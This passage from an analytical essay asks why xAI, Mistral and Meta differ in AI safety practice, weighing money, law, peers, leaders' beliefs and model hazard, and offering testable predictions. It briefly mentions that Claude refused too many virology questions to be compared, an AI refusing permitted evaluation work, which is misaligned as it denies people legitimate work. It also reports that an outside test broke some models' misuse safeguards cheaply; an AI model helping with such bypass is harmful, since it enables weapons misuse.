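An outside test in July 2026 supports some of this criticism. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 cost under $300, while those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held. But good overall safety practice evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards against misuse, since Google's Gemini 3.1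 Pro also broke for under $300 even though Google DeepMind scored three times as high as xAI in the index.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has made more direct accusations. He left in September 2025 and sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). In the complaint, he says he repeatedly criticised xAI for not prioritising safety while developing Grok, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reports that he also testified about Grok at a New York City Council hearing in October. Kim now heads an AI safety think tank and has a financial interest in winning his case. His claims fit the reviewers' findings but remain allegations.

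Mistral has published little about safety. It still has no published safety framework, and it did poorly on outside safety benchmarks. It told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights. It also said that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral takes a similar position on military work, where the institute found that it disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy its systems.

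### What each explanation would have predicted

The next table shows the level of safety practice we would have expected from each of the six proposed causes. For race position, we assume that falling behind makes a developer careless, which is the common view but has little evidence.

| Cause | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | High: very large profits | Fairly high: rich backers | Low: little revenue |
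| Race position | Low: behind and trying to catch up | Low: behind | Low: far behind |
| Ownership | Depends on Zuckerberg | Depends on Musk | Fairly low: no special body to protect a mission |
| Liability | High: can pay, and often sued | Fairly high: part of a rich group | Low: few assets, open weights |
| Law | Rising: new state and EU duties | Rising: the same laws, and signed the EU Code's safety chapter | Rising: EU duties, and signed the whole Code |
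| Peers | Fairly high: in the Frontier Model Forum | Low: not a member | Low: not a member |
| **What happened** | **1.32, rising** | **0.65, falling** | **0.33, no earlier grade** |

Mistral's low grade fits four or five of the six causes, so we can't tell from it which of them matters. Mistral is a small company with little revenue, open weights, a weaker model and no seat in the Forum, and any of these would lead us to expect a low grade. Law is the clear exception, because Mistral came last even though it faces EU rules and accepted the whole Code. But its grade predates the EU's power to impose fines, so we can conclude only that rules without penalties had little visible effect on Mistral.

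xAI is harder to explain. Money and liability both predict a better grade than it received, and law predicts an improvement where there was a decline. Its race position fits, but Meta was also behind and moved in the opposite direction. Meta had every reason to rush Muse Spark, its first model after a nine-month rebuild, and yet it tested that model more thoroughly than its earlier ones. One company can't refute a tendency, but this case does show that a developer can try to catch up and improve its safety practice at the same time.

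"Peers" is the only cause in the table that clearly separates Meta from both xAI and Mistral, but it doesn't explain the timing. Meta was already in the Forum when it scored a D in winter, so something else must have changed before summer. Meta's profits and Zuckerberg's majority of the votes don't explain the timing either, because both were already in place in winter.

Liability may have changed somewhat. The reviewers mention a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which could have made its managers more cautious in general. But it gave them no specific reason to test whether Muse Spark could help someone make a biological weapon, which was the focus of much of the new work. California's SB 53 had also taken effect, but it covers both Meta and xAI, so it can't by itself explain why one rose and the other fell.

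### What the leaders believe

In the model above, leaders who think an accident is more likely spend more on preventing it, whatever their company's finances.

Mistral fits this explanation best. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in 2024 that the debate about existential risk was "ill defined" and that there was little scientific evidence behind it, including for the claim that language models can help create biological weapons. In 2026 he called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics". A company led by someone with these views has little reason to pay for tests of whether its models can help create biological weapons. But Mistral would save money and face less regulation if others agreed with Mensch, so his company's position could partly explain his views.

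Musk, by contrast, has long warned publicly about AI. He called it humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, nine years before he founded xAI. In 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent, and in 2026 he told a jury that it could kill everyone. Two of xAI's co-founders signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman was publicly giving similar warnings about machine intelligence by 2015, yet xAI now scores 0.65 and OpenAI 2.28.

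A leader who believes in the danger may still not spend on safety if they think the spending would achieve little. In the model, halving the chance of an accident costs about $35 million. If a firm's managers believe it costs about $690 million (a k of 0.001), their best choice is to spend nothing, even if the firm bears all the harm and they still put the risk at 10 percent.

Some of Musk's remarks suggest such pessimism. In 2025 he said that AI, not humans, would be in charge in the long term. He may also think that the most important safety measure is for xAI to win the race, in which case fear of AI would be a reason to hurry. Outsiders can't tell which of these beliefs, if either, explains xAI's conduct.

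Meta provides the best evidence that leaders matter, because its leaders changed. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta focused more on present-day risks than on "longer-term theoretical risks" such as deception by AI, though he took biological weapons more seriously. Before joining Meta, Wang co-wrote a 2025 paper warning that superintelligent systems could help rogue actors engineer biological weapons and attack critical infrastructure. The framework Meta published under him covers both dangers, as well as loss of control.

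New leaders can also bring safety practices with them, as may have happened in a small way at Meta. The company tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which researchers at Wang's former company had developed with a university team, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*.

Wang may be investing in safety more for commercial reasons than to prevent catastrophe. In 2026 he argued that people would not trust Meta with an AI that knew them intimately unless it behaved responsibly. Meta also changed how it releases models. Anyone could download its earlier Llama models, but it provides Muse Spark through its own products and a developer interface. This lets Meta add filters and monitor users, so some of its improvement may come from the switch to closed models.

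Public statements are weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe. The institute's reviewers found that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' actions. Musk personally supported California's SB 1047, while xAI has said almost nothing about AI regulation. Internal decisions to delay a release or hire safety staff would be much better evidence.

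### Inexperience and poor management

A young company might neglect safety because it hasn't yet written the procedures or hired the right people. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, the three companies with failing grades, were all founded in 2023. At first sight, age explains these grades better than money or law does.

But Anthropic was about two years old when it published the industry's first safety framework. Its founders had worked at OpenAI and already knew how to test large models, so experience may matter more than a company's age. Meta Superintelligence Labs was less than a year old when it produced Meta's most detailed safety report so far, though it could draw on Meta's existing lawyers, security staff and review procedures. xAI's grade fell as it gained experience, which counts against this explanation.

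xAI and Mistral also don't look badly managed in general. Both built competitive models within a few years, which takes a great deal of organisation. xAI had answered the institute's earlier surveys, so it knew how to do so when it ignored the latest one. Mistral could write a basic safety framework in a few weeks. When a capable company leaves cheap and simple tasks undone, low priority is a more likely reason than lack of skill.

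Lack of skill better explains failures at companies that are clearly trying. Meta had safety procedures and an outside testing firm, and its model still reached the internet because someone misconfigured the test. More money might not have prevented that. A company can invest heavily in safety and still have serious incidents, which is another reason not to judge its investment by incidents alone.

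### Whether a weaker model needs less safety work

A more serious defence of the laggards is that weaker models can do less damage. If Mistral's models are much less dangerous than OpenAI's, Mistral may be right to test them less, and its low grade would not be evidence that it underinvests in safety relative to its rivals.

In the earlier model, developer A spends $69 million on safety. If its AI model were half as dangerous, it would spend only $35 million, the same as developer B, for whom each safety dollar costs twice as much. But A's remaining risk would still be 2.5 percent, whereas B's is 5 percent. An outsider who saw only the budgets couldn't tell a developer with a safer AI model from one that was cutting corners.

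Meta's July report compares Muse Spark with stronger rivals, which helps show how much less hazardous models behind the frontier are. The figures are the percentage of each test that the model passed. Meta left Claude out of the virology comparison because Claude refused too many questions.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
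| Solving problems in virology experiments (VCT) | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 | – |
| Hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 | 78.8 |
| Longer attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |

The defence is partly right about cyberattacks. Muse Spark 1.1 completed almost none of the longer attack scenarios, while GPT-5.5 completed about a quarter. In virology, however, the two models were practically equal. Even Meta's weaker April model came within three points of GPT-5.5, and Meta rated the April model high risk for biological and chemical weapons before safeguards. A company can therefore be well behind the leaders overall and still have a model that needs strong protection against one kind of misuse.

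Any advantage may also be short-lived. In three months Muse Spark went from solving about two-thirds of the hacking puzzles to more than nine-tenths. Hiring safety researchers and building reliable tests takes time, so a developer that waits until its model is dangerous will probably be too late to protect it properly.

Releasing a model's weights weakens the defence further, because the developer can't recall the model if somebody later combines it with better tools. An open model therefore needs more careful testing before release than a closed model with the same abilities. Meta's framework reflects this by giving a move from closed to open release as an example of a change that calls for a new risk report.

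Mistral answers that customers can build the controls they need. That is reasonable for a bank that wants a reliable chatbot, but someone who wants to misuse the model won't add controls. Mistral also argues that independent researchers can examine open models, and that it is dangerous to let a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone. Open models do make outside research easier, but that research starts after anyone can download the model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models had the worst safety record when acting as autonomous agents, according to a tracker launched around the start of December 2026. This result describes average behaviour and doesn't show that openness caused it.

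The main problem with this defence is that a company must test its model to know that the hazard is small. Some of the tests in the table are public benchmarks that Mistral could run cheaply. If Mistral Large 3 did badly on them, Mistral could easily answer its critics by publishing the results. Until it publishes such results, nobody outside the company has good grounds for accepting the smaller-hazard argument, though it might be true of Mistral.

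### Why nine companies are too few

Researchers often separate causes with regression, which estimates how much each one adds to a score while holding the others constant. The AI Safety Index has only nine scores, and a regression with six causes and a baseline must estimate seven numbers, which leaves almost no data to check them against. Adding beliefs, experience and hazard would bring the total to ten numbers, more than there are scores. Many different sets of estimates would then fit the scores perfectly, and the regression could generally fit nine random scores just as well.

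The causes also tend to occur together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead the race and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The five companies from Z.ai down to Mistral neither lead nor belong. Only Meta is a member without being a leader, so how much of the gap we attribute to leading and how much to membership depends entirely on Meta.

The five outsiders average 0.64, Meta scored 1.32 and the three leaders average 2.32. In a simple regression on these two causes, Forum membership would add 0.68 points and leading the race another 1.00. If Meta had kept its winter score, membership would add only 0.36 to 0.53 points, and leading the race up to 1.32. The change in one company's score would therefore reduce the estimated effect of membership by a fifth to a half.

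Scoring the same nine companies again in further editions of the index adds little information about causes that stay the same, such as a company's country or founder. The companies also copy each other and respond to the same events, so their scores are not independent.

Changes within one company are more informative than differences between companies, because they rule out anything that stayed the same as an explanation. Meta's profits, founder and Forum membership can't easily explain its improvement between winter and summer. Its new leaders, its switch to closed models and the new laws could still explain it.

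Meta's score rose by at least 0.15 points while xAI's fell by 0.52, a difference of at least 0.67. New laws can't explain this difference if they affected both companies equally. This difference-in-differences comparison is only suggestive, because it has one company on each side and no summer survey from xAI.

Internal records would be far more useful than another set of grades. Monthly figures for safety staff, testing time and computing power would show whether Meta's spending rose when Wang arrived, when SB 53 took effect or when the company stopped releasing weights. Kim's lawsuit might eventually make similar records from xAI public, if it gets far enough for the court to order their disclosure.

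### Four predictions

Each prediction below tests one explanation, and outsiders should be able to check the results. The probabilities are rough judgements, and the third applies only if its condition is met.

| Explanation tested | Prediction | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced law raises the minimum | By 31 December 2027, Mistral publishes a safety framework and reports biological and cyber tests for its newest flagship model | 65% | Either is still missing on that date |
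| A shortage of money was not holding xAI back | xAI scores below 1.17, its winter 2025 score, in the summer 2027 AI Safety Index | 70% | A score of 1.17 or more |
| Losing the lead does not make a developer careless | If OpenAI or Google DeepMind drops out of the top three developers for six months before the end of 2027, it still gives an outside tester more than two weeks with its next flagship model | 70% | Its longest test falls to two weeks or less while the other company's does not |
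| A smaller hazard does not explain weak safeguards | On 1 December 2027, the newest xAI and Mistral models are worse at refusing harmful requests than OpenAI and Anthropic models of similar capability | 75% | They do as well or better |

The prediction about Mistral could fail for two reasons. If the EU's AI Office never presses the company to comply, a missing framework would be evidence of weak enforcement. If the office orders Mistral to comply and Mistral still doesn't test its models, that would be much stronger evidence against law as a remedy. Mistral might also satisfy the office with documents it keeps private, so an official finding would be better evidence of whether it complied than its website.

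After SpaceX's share sale, lack of money should no longer limit xAI's safety work. New laws could also improve xAI's framework, but even a framework as good as Anthropic's would raise xAI's overall score only to about 1.0, so it would have to improve in other domains too to reach 1.17. If xAI reached that score under its current leaders, the case that lack of money had held it back would be much stronger.

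The race prediction relies on testing times that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have previously given the Future of Life Institute, and on the Arena leaderboard, which the institute used to select companies by capability. If neither company loses its place on the leaderboard by the end of 2027, the prediction will remain untested. If one loses its place and also stops reporting its testing times, that would be a bad sign, but not proof that its tests had become shorter.

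To test the last prediction, researchers can use a new measure from Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). It scores how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when someone tries to trick them. Artificial Analysis also ranks models by general capability, so researchers can compare a new Mistral model with an older or smaller OpenAI model that is about equally capable. If their safeguards were equally good, Mistral's weak record would look more like a reasonable response to a smaller hazard. The measure covers only refusals, so a company could do well on it and still neglect cybersecurity, staffing or the risk of losing control of its models.
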